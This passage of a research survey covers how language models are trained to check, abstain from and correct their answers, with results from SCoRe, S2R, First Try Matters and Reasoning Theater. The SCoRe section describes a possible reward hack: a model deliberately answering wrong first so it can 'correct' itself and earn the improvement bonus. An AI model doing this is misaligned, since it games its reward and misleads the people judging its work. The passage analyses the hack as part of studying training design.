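| Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | 0 | 485 | 0 |
| Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| Outcome reward minus squared error | 490 | 614 | 492 |

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer and no check, the model does best by always abstaining, since its answers are only 70% likely to be right. With the reliable check, it can give the 725 answers that pass, gaining 665 points for the right ones and losing 180 for the 60 wrong ones, for a net score of 485.

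A penalty rewards a check only if the result would change what the model does. After the reliable check, a passed answer is about 92% likely to be right and a failed one about 13%, so the check is useful for any target in between. For the weak check the figures are 71% and 54%, so it changes nothing at any target in the table. Squared error rewards any information about whether an answer is right, but the weak check provides so little that it adds only 2 points.

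Penalties for wrong answers give a model a reason to check its work, even if it doesn't fix the mistakes it finds, but only if it can already tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones. The judges that Zhou and colleagues tested often accepted a strong model's mistakes, and Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from checking their own work. If a model can't judge its own answers well, the reward for checking them may be too small to learn from.

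### Teaching models to abstain

Wu, Liu and colleagues first tried the most direct method. They stated a random target in the prompt for each mathematics question and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the matching penalty. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target was, which was too often when the target was 0.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training method. Like DeepSeek's, the method compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

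Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted scores are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the scores are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted scores are again 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of that difference, and these groups were rare.

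He and colleagues left out the division. They also shrank all the scores for high targets as training went on, because large penalties would otherwise dominate it. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way went from abstaining on 19% of questions to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the instruction, but its accuracy fell short of the 90% required by the highest target, especially on obscure facts.

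A model can also learn to abstain all the time. *KARL* (2026) reports this "abstention collapse" on factual questions with fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1. Arora and colleagues saw a small Qwen3 model stop answering altogether when they gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Once a model abstains on nearly every attempt, it produces hardly any right answers for training to reinforce.

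Their solution was to maximise a different quantity,

(1 − *c*) × log P(right) + *c* × log(1 − P(wrong)),

where *c* is the value of abstaining. As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training pushes hard against giving up. They trained one model with five values of *c*, each with its own instruction, from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses.

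On problems from the AIME competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model had often been guessing before. At most 21% of its answers had been right, and under the cautious instruction it abstained on at least 73% of the problems.

Not all attempts have worked as well. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on short factual questions with several versions of reinforcement learning, but the differences between versions were too uncertain to show a consistent gain. One reason may be that when the model answers on every attempt at a question, changing the target shifts all the scores by the same amount, which disappears when training subtracts the average score. The model therefore has to abstain on some attempts before training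 can teach it when to abstain.

A separate copy of the model was better at judging which answers to show. Terven and colleagues trained the copy on 8,000 of the original model's answers, labelled right or wrong. On TriviaQA, a quiz test, the system answered 30.9% of questions with the copy as judge, compared with 20.2% when it relied on the original model's own adjusted confidence. The error rate among its answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. What the copy had learned about the model's errors transferred only partly to a second set of questions, where the system scored below zero and would have done better by always abstaining.

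### Whether penalties teach checking

A model trained with penalties for wrong answers could abstain because it has checked its answer and found a problem. It could also learn which kinds of questions it usually gets wrong and decline to answer them without checking anything. Both reduce wrong answers, and the model gets the same reward for abstaining either way.

Arora and colleagues print some reasoning that looks like real checking. In one problem, their penalised model noticed a discrepancy, wrote that it might have made a mistake in the derivation, and abstained. The model with ordinary outcome rewards found a similar mismatch but guessed. In other examples, the penalised model gave up because it was short of time or couldn't recall a technique. The researchers didn't count how often a check came before an abstention, so these examples don't show how common that was.

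If training taught models to find and repair more mistakes, they should also get more answers right when they have to answer every question. He and colleagues tested this by setting the target to 0. Across all the test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% after training with penalties and 58.2% after training with ordinary outcome rewards. A larger model scored 64.1% and 64.0%, respectively. The penalties had taught the models which answers to withhold without teaching them to produce better ones.

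Wu, Liu and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. When they switched from stated targets to the squared-error reward, their model got 39.5% of 100 very hard mathematics problems right, compared with 36.1% after ordinary outcome rewards. It also scored higher on two years of AIME problems, by 5.0 and 1.3 percentage points. These tests are small, and the results varied. A version of the reward that punished misplaced confidence more heavily gained 3.0 points on one year's AIME problems but lost 0.4 on the other year's.

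In Damani and colleagues' design, the model analyses its uncertainty only after it has given its answer, so an analysis that exposes a mistake can lower the stated confidence but can't change the answer. When the researchers tested the model without the written analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of the model trained on outcomes alone. Asking the outcome-trained model to write an analysis reduced its error only to 0.34. So most of the improvement came from the reward, and the model could state a fairly accurate confidence without writing about its doubts.

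Wu, Liu and colleagues found something similar in a by-product of ordinary training. They trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from the text so far. Its prediction at the end of an answer was among their best measures of confidence, although no one had rewarded the model for self-assessment. Within a solution, the critic's prediction dropped when the text reached a contradiction and rose when a check confirmed a result, but it didn't drop at the step where the mistake had occurred. A model could use a signal like this to recognize that its answer may be wrong, but not to find the step that needs repair.

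Penalties can still improve results when the model has another way to act when it is uncertain. Damani and colleagues drew several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which beat ordinary majority voting. In Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, Arora and colleagues gave half a point for ending the game without hitting a mine. The model won 77.4% of games, up from 67.4%, and hit a mine in 6.0%, down from 17.0%. They suggest that caution kept the model in games it could still win. But a smaller reward for safe play slightly lowered the share of wins.

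A model that abstains on a mathematics problem gets no such second chance. If it suspects that 96 is the wrong price for the jacket, a penalty for wrong answers makes "I don't know" score better than 96, but the correct answer, 100, still scores highest. Training with the penalty therefore rewards the model for working out the right price, as an ordinary outcome reward does, and also rewards it for noticing when it can't. But a lucky guess of 100 gets the same score as a careful calculation, and only a grader that reads the reasoning could distinguish them.

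## Whether the checks that reasoning models write change their answers

If rewards for right answers (outcome rewards) already teach models to check their work, developers have little reason to grade the reasoning as well. The best evidence that outcome rewards teach checking comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor to R1 that DeepSeek trained with these rewards and no example answers.

### The case that outcome rewards are enough

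According to *DeepSeek-R1*, answers written by people are not always good models to imitate, because they often leave out reflection and verification. R1-Zero was trained without such answers, and a check could raise its reward only by making the answer right. Yet over 10,400 training steps, the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in its output rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. The DeepSeek team calls this change an "aha moment", a phrase the model wrote while solving an equation with nested square roots. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

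The argument is that checking sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, so attempts that include checks tend to score above average, and training makes them more common. Nobody has to define a good check or build a grader that a model could learn to fool. Reasoning models also have almost no self-correction blind spot, so they can evidently act on a mistake in their own text.

Changes in text length make DeepSeek's word counts harder to interpret. The team's list includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long text, and R1-Zero's texts became much longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH problems averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 before reinforcement learning. With this eightfold increase, most of the listed words may have become no more frequent per page, although "wait" clearly did.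 At step 8,200, about when "wait" surged, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and it reports that accuracy and length both jumped as a result.

R1 is weaker evidence than R1-Zero because DeepSeek fine-tuned it before reinforcement learning on thousands of examples whose reasoning included reflection and verification. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid, first-person style of thinking mostly reflects the company's design choices.

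### What the base model already wrote

A base model is trained only to predict the next word. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to the base model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, and it already wrote "Aha!", "wait" and suggestions to verify the problem. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it stopped partway and wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." These phrases may come from the web pages in its training data, which by DeepSeek's account contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

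Outcome rewards may still be enough to increase checking in a model that already does some, as in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments with Countdown, but R1-Zero is not evidence that they can create checking in a model that does none.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also suggest that some of the extra length came from a quirk of the training method, which divides the signal from each attempt by the attempt's length. This means that the longer a wrong answer is, the less each of its tokens is penalized. A wrong answer with an adjusted score of −1 gets a penalty of 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.000125 per token if it is 8,000 tokens long. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting longer during training.

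They then tested whether R1-Zero's checks improved its answers. For each question on which the model had checked itself in at least one of eight answers, they drew 100 new answers and compared those with and without self-checking. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-checking were no more accurate than those without, which is roughly what chance would produce if checking made no difference. But the comparison could hide a real benefit, because a model may check more when its solution is going badly.

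The result also depends on what counts as self-checking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that R1-Zero is reconsidering. Liu, Chen and colleagues excluded "wait" because it produced too many false positives. They searched for a small set of more specific phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", and cross-checked the matches with a second model, GPT-4o-mini. Even "check again" could mislead them, since one solution used it to mean trying the next number in a sequence.

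### Comparing answers before and after

A check matters if a different result would have led to a different answer. The simplest evidence is that the model changes its answer after checking. The wording of a check can't show that it matters, because a model might write "Let me double-check. Yes, 96 is correct" whether or not it has redone the sum.

*First Try Matters* looks for such changes in eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Developers had trained four of them by reinforcement learning and four on the output of other reasoning models. The researchers collected 3,427 outputs from each model on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier American competition), Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. Another language model marked every line of the reasoning that stated a candidate answer, and a program judged whether each candidate was right.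 People checked 426 of the marked candidates and agreed with 94% of them.

Everything a model writes after its first candidate answer counts as reflection. A step from one candidate to the next is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, and corrective if a right answer replaces a wrong one. The remaining steps replace a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another. In all eight models, over 90% of the steps were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%. Depending on the model, reflection took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

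The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of a sensible allocation of effort. On hard problems, they took longer to reach a first answer and then produced fewer further candidate answers.

### What the figures leave out

These figures may understate how often models correct themselves, because the study starts counting at the first candidate answer and misses every mistake that a model catches earlier. If a model starts to take 20% of 80, notices that the discount applied to the original price, and then writes 100, it has corrected itself, but the study counts 100 as a correct first answer. In every model's output, more than half of the tokens came before the first candidate, so there was a lot of room for such corrections.

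A sound check should confirm a right answer. Suppose a model states four candidate answers in each chain of thought, about the average in the sample that people checked, and one chain in five starts with a wrong answer. A perfect checker would fix each wrong answer at the second candidate and confirm everything else. Every five chains would contain fifteen steps after the first candidates. One would be corrective (about 7%) and the other fourteen confirmatory (93%). A confirmatory share above 90% could therefore come from excellent checking or from no checking at all.

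The category also counts repeating a wrong answer as confirmation, just like repeating a right one. A more useful measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection removes. An experiment in the same paper lets us estimate this for one model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained a small detector to spot the first candidate answer and ended the reasoning there. The table compares the results with those of the full chain of thought. The fourth column divides the gain in accuracy from the full chain by the share of answers that were wrong when the model stopped early.

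| Test | Right when stopped at first candidate (%) | Right with full chain (%) | Errors removed by continuing, net (%) | Tokens saved by stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 19 | 29 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 17 | 23 |
| AMC | 90.0 | 93.0 | 30 | 37 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 54 | 49 |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9 | 80.2 | 14 | 28 |
| Average | 80.9 | 84.7 | 20 | 30 |

On average, continuing removed about a fifth of the errors and took 43% more tokens. The average gain of 3.8 points is larger than any of the eight models gained from reflection in the main analysis, so the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer, and the true benefit is probably a little smaller.

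Reflection removed more than half of the errors on MATH-500, the easiest set, but only about one in six on AIME 2025. This fits the earlier evidence that models repair slips more easily than misunderstandings. These checks change some answers, but they leave about four in five wrong first answers uncorrected.

### Where the gains from training come from

Training on long, reflective chains of thought improves models a lot, even though reflection changes few answers. *First Try Matters* tested whether reflection explains the improvement by varying how much of it the training examples contained. It took chains of thought that repeated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off at the first through sixth candidate answers. The model that had written each chain then finished it with a final answer. Each of the six datasets contained 28 million tokens, so the one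 with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the one with the least.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models that had not been trained to reason, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each dataset. Models trained on chains cut at the sixth candidate answer were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on chains cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote an extra 5,636 tokens of reflection per problem. The researchers suggest that repeated checks in the training data show a model several routes to the same answer, which helps it choose a good route at the start.

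These examples mostly repeated right answers, so they could hardly have taught a model to replace wrong ones. The separate experiment described earlier tested whether examples with corrections would do so. Llama's chance of following a wrong candidate with a right one stayed between 5% and 6%, and Qwen's at about 4%, whether none or all of the examples contained a correction.

The result most relevant to the argument about outcome rewards comes from comparing two models before and after reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, while its gain from reflection grew by only 0.1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. An outcome reward is the same whether a model gets an answer right at once or corrects it later, and in these two models nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers. However, both models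 had already learned to reflect from R1's chains of thought, so the comparison is weak evidence of how reinforcement learning changes a base model. Some of the better first answers may also have come from corrections the models made before their first candidate answer.

### Removing the word "wait"

Researchers can also test whether a check matters by preventing it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied checks that only affirm what the model has just written, such as a repeated calculation that ends with "that's correct". They had a language model label these checks, and its labels matched their own 80.6% of the time.

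When a model was about to seriously reconsider something, it usually gave a high probability to an opening word such as "Wait". The probability was lower before an affirming check, and when the researchers sampled several continuations from the same point, the model often went on with the solution instead of checking it.

The researchers therefore set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it fell below a threshold, without retraining the models. Outputs became 18.7% shorter for the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, and 8.4% shorter for Qwen3-32B, with about the same accuracy. So models can lose many of their checks without harm. The experiment does not show that checks in general are useless, because the researchers left the more probable uses of "wait" alone and a model could still begin a check with another word.

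### When the answer is settled before the reasoning ends

A check can leave the answer unchanged because it was sound and found nothing wrong, or because the answer was already fixed and the check had no effect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by looking inside the network. They tested a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions take several steps of reasoning.

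They used three methods to find out how early in a chain of thought the final answer was available:

- A probe read the network's activations up to a given point and predicted which option the model would eventually choose.
- The researchers cut the chain off at that point and made the model answer immediately.
- A different language model read only the text so far and named the answer if the text had settled on one.

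If the first two methods can identify the answer long before a reader of the text can, the researchers call the reasoning in between "performative". It reads as if the model were still working out an answer that its activations already contain.

On MMLU-Redux this happened often. In one example, the question was what people had meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident of the final choice before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the reader of the text mostly became accurate at about the same time, particularly for DeepSeek-R1, so the reasoning there seems to have helped the model reach its answer.

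Stopping early gave similar results. When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the system kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, but reduced token use by only half.

The researchers then looked at steps in which the text showed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. If such steps were only a habit of style, they should be just as common when the model's confidence in its answer is high. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up about 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others.

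Boppana and colleagues conclude that changes of course are genuine, and their abstract says these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. Their figures support a weaker claim. Changes of course are about twice as common when the model is unsure, but they still appear in one step out of fifty when it is sure. The evidence on timing is also mixed. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in confidence as at other times on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to change course before the model's confidence shifted, and the results also varied with the number of steps the researchers counted.

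Some checks do change the answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached about 90%. At the 38th step the model considered how the two versions differ, and then its text and the probe's prediction both switched to another option.

This example also shows the limits of calling confident reasoning performative. The probe predicts what the model will answer, not whether the answer is right, and a model that is 90% settled can still change its answer. Rechecking a settled answer may waste tokens on most questions but be useful on a few. A model that had wrongly settled on 96 as the jacket's price would look just as settled as one that had settled on 100, and checking would be more useful in its case.

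### Recovering from a bad start

A more demanding test is to put a model on the wrong track and see whether its checks bring it back. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did this with five models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They began each model's chain of thought with text of one of four kinds:

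- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- reasoning about the right question that ended in a wrong answer

The model could then continue for as long as it liked.

When the researchers showed the models such text separately and asked whether it was helpful, the larger ones almost always recognised reasoning about an unrelated question. They were much worse at recognising wrong solutions to the right question. When the same text opened their own chain of thought, all the models lost accuracy, by as much as 92%. Even the unrelated reasoning greatly reduced accuracy, so being able to recognise a problem when asked did not ensure that the models noticed it unprompted.

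The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures that opened with a short piece of reasoning about an unrelated question. In 29 of them, the model had at least one "aha moment", but it only reconsidered details within the wrong line of thought. For example, it might recheck a step in a geometry problem without noticing that the user had asked about number theory. In 16 of 30 successes, the model noticed the mix-up in its chain of thought. In nine, it returned to the real question only when writing the final response, and in the other five it was right by luck.

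Checks differ in what they compare. A step can agree with the step before it and still be irrelevant to the question. Backward verification would catch that because it returns to the facts in the question, but most of the "aha moments" in the failures did not go back to those facts.

Larger models were no better at this. When the opening was a short piece of unrelated reasoning, the smallest of the five was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Explicitly telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the bad opening helped most when the opening contained a full solution to the wrong problem or a wrong solution to the right one. In those cases it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but to at most about half the models' normal accuracy.

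These results seem to conflict with the near-absence of a blind spot in reasoning models, probably because the researchers planted different amounts of text. Tsui's items contained a wrong answer or a flawed solution, whereas Yang and colleagues often supplied a whole chain of thought, including false starts and reassurances. Models rarely produce reasoning about an unrelated question on their own, so that part of the experiment is weak evidence about everyday mistakes. The wrong solutions are closer to ordinary use because they came from a smaller model in the same family and resemble what the larger models might write on a bad attempt.

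Yang and colleagues could not run this experiment on commercial models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the companies do not give users access to the chain of thought. The studies of phrases, candidate answers and internal confidence also used open-weight models, so none measured how often checks change the answers of the leading commercial models.

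## Rewarding correction and accurate self-assessment

An outcome reward gives no extra points for a correction, so developers who want more correction can reward it directly. They can reward improvement, as when a model answers 96 for the jacket and then changes its answer to 100. Or they can reward accurate judgement, as when a model answers 96 and then marks that answer as wrong, even if it never gives the right price.

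### Why fine-tuning on corrections fell short

The best-known method of rewarding improvement is SCoRe, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, when reasoning models were just appearing. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash before turning to reinforcement learning. The model attempted a problem from MATH, was told that its solution might contain an error, and then tried again. It received the same message whether or not its first solution was right.

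They built two types of training examples from the model's own work. "Real corrections" were cases where the model had replaced a wrong solution with a right one. "Paired solutions" were a wrong solution followed by a right one the model had written separately. Each set also had a larger version that included cases where both solutions were right, which should teach the model to leave right answers alone. The table gives percentages of all test problems, with SCoRe's results in the last row.

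| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Real corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Real corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Paired solutions | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired solutions, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

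A model trained only on real corrections learned to change its answers but not when to do so, because every real correction includes a changed answer. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same mostly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it then corrected fewer wrong answers. In the fifth row, the second attempt was right exactly when the first was. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". The fine-tuned models often made no edits.

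The other problem was distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training examples and the mistakes the model makes after training. As training on paired solutions continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. In programming, fine-tuning on paired solutions also raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But reviewing its own programs lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%. Wu, Kapur and colleagues later found similar results with inserted errors.

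### A bonus for improvement

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own latest attempts, so the model practices correcting the mistakes it currently makes. But it can still learn to leave its first answer unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model for a right second attempt, both attempts improved by about the same amount, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. A model can score equally well on the training problems by correcting its mistakes or by making its first attempt as good as possible and repeating it.

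SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt and heavily penalises any change in how the model writes its first attempt. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. First attempts stay about as flawed as before, so the model can raise its score only by improving on them in the second attempt.

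The second stage rewards both attempts for being right and adds a bonus to the second attempt's score,

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. The table uses 2 to keep the numbers small.

| First attempt, second attempt | Score for first | Score for second | Total | Total without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
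| Wrong, right | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, repairing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one give the same total. With it, they differ by 4 points.

### Whether the bonus rewards a bad first attempt

The totals in the table point to a possible trick. A wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 points, while two right attempts earn only 2. In general the total is

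(1 + α)r₂ + (1 − α)r₁,

so whenever α is above 1, a right first attempt lowers it. A model trained on the total could learn to answer 96 on purpose and then "correct" it to 100. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warn that rewarding only the difference between attempts may have this effect. It would be a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

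SCoRe trains the first attempt on that attempt's score alone, not on the total, and the bonus affects only the second attempt. A correct first attempt therefore earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, whatever happens afterwards. Cho and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing the trick, but the separate scores are probably the main safeguard, because the heavy penalty applies in the first stage, which has no bonus. The bonus also did no visible harm to first attempts, since 60.0% were correct both with and without it.

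Cho and colleagues propose a different reward for the whole sequence. With their settings, it comes to

0.5r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂ − 0.5r₁,

where each r is the share of tests that a program passes. Two perfect programs earn 0.5 and a useless program followed by a perfect one earns 1, so this formula weakens the incentive to fail first but does not remove it. They nevertheless report better first programs after training. One likely reason is that their small models rarely changed anything. When the second program by Qwen2.5-1.5B was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For such a model, a bad first program usually means a bad second one.

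The same habit made SCoRe fail on this model. Because the model's two programs were almost the same, the penalty that kept the first from changing also kept the second from changing, and the reward fell to zero. SCoRe seems to need a model that already makes real changes when asked to revise.

### How much the bonus achieved

SCoRe training raised the share of wrong answers that Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected on review from 9.7% to 14.5%, and cut the share of right answers that it made wrong from 30% to 2.3%. Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Most of that 15.6-point improvement came from making fewer right answers wrong (14.4 points) rather than correcting more wrong ones (1.2 points).

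Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts is a tougher comparison for SCoRe than the untrained model. A model trained this way scored 61.8% on its first attempts, but 59.4% after reviewing its answers. SCoRe's second attempts scored 64.4%, which beats the ordinary model's first attempts by 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems, but the model had to write about twice as much.

The extra writing was still a good use of computation. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting on 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4%, while writing 16 solutions, correcting each one and voting on the results raised it by 10.5%. In the early studies of prompted review, voting on separate solutions always did better than review.

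The gain from review was larger in programming. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 52.4% on its first attempt at HumanEval and 64.6% on its second. Before training, it scored 53.7% and 56.7%. Both stages contributed to the gain in mathematics, where review added 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Further rounds of review helped only slightly, perhaps because Kumar and colleagues had trained the model on just two attempts.

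### Scoring the checks as well as the answers

SCoRe needs a message to start the second attempt, but in *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to attempt, check and retry within a single answer. They first fine-tuned each model on 3,000 to 5,000 examples, each with one to four attempts and a check after every attempt. The last attempt was right, and any earlier ones were wrong, with checks that caught the mistake. Easier problems had fewer attempts, sometimes only the right one. The model had produced the failed attempts itself, and the training did not score them, so the model did not learn to imitate them.

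The checks were a form of backward verification. In one example, the model has to find a number, given that 27 increased by twice that number is 39. It answers 6, and the check doubles 6, adds 27 and gets 39. Ma and colleagues asked for checks that don't re-solve the problem because they had found that existing models usually do so when asked to check an answer.

They then compared two rewards. The outcome reward gave 1 point if the last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong. The process reward applied the same scoring to every attempt and to the verdict of every check. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

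| Training | Verdicts that were right (%) | Wrong attempts detected (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 61.6 | 66.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Then process reward | 74.6 | 64.8 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 66.5 | 70.1 | 13.6 | 1.0 |

The process reward, which scored each check, made more of the model's verdicts correct, but the model detected slightly fewer of its mistakes. The outcome reward did slightly better on correction and final accuracy. Average accuracy over seven mathematics tests was 62.4% with the outcome reward, 62.0% with the process reward and 59.3% with fine-tuning alone. For Qwen2-7B, a weaker model, the two rewards led to about equal final accuracy. So a model that has already learned to check and retry may not need a separate reward for each check.

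*S2R* reports as its main result that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after fine-tuning on 3,111 examples. This is weak evidence that training on correction helps, because fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview raised accuracy to 80.2%.

### Training a model only to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, dropped the reward for solving and rewarded only judgement. Each training step went as follows:

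1. The model writes eight solutions to each of a batch of mathematics problems.
2. A program compares every answer with the key and labels it right or wrong.
3. The software discards malformed solutions, and problems on which all eight answers were wrong. From the rest it picks equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, spread over many problems.
4. The model receives a problem with one of these solutions and judges whether the solution is right. It earns the reward if its verdict matches the label.

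The equal numbers matter because a weak model's solutions are mostly wrong, so it could otherwise earn most of the reward by rejecting everything.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training to solve the same problems. In the table, the solving figures are averages over six tests, and the judging figures are the share of correct verdicts on solutions by another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

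| Model | Judging, before training (%) | Judging, trained to solve (%) | Judging, trained to judge (%) | Solving, trained to solve (%) | Solving, trained to judge (%) | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

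Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judgement and made the middle one's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge. Their largest model does not fit this conclusion well, since both kinds of training improved its judgement by about the same amount. They tested only three models, all small, so it is hard to tell whether the difference between the two kinds of training would disappear in larger ones.

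More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solutions were, on average, about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. This was not hard to achieve, at least for the smallest model, because training to solve had raised its MATH-500 score only from 52.2% to 54.2% when its answers were chosen by a vote over 32 solutions. Models trained to judge also did worse on some tests. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to solve.

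Models trained to judge solutions wrote much shorter ones themselves, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models recognise when a solution is likely to be wrong, check it in those cases, and skip pointless checks elsewhere. Judging may also help simply because it is good practice in solving problems, since Zhou and colleagues found that models often judge an answer by working out their own.

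To test whether the 7-billion-parameter model had learned to catch errors while reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4.1 put mistakes into the openings of 1,545 solutions. The model trained to judge recovered far more often than the one trained to solve. But models catch planted mistakes like these more easily than their own.

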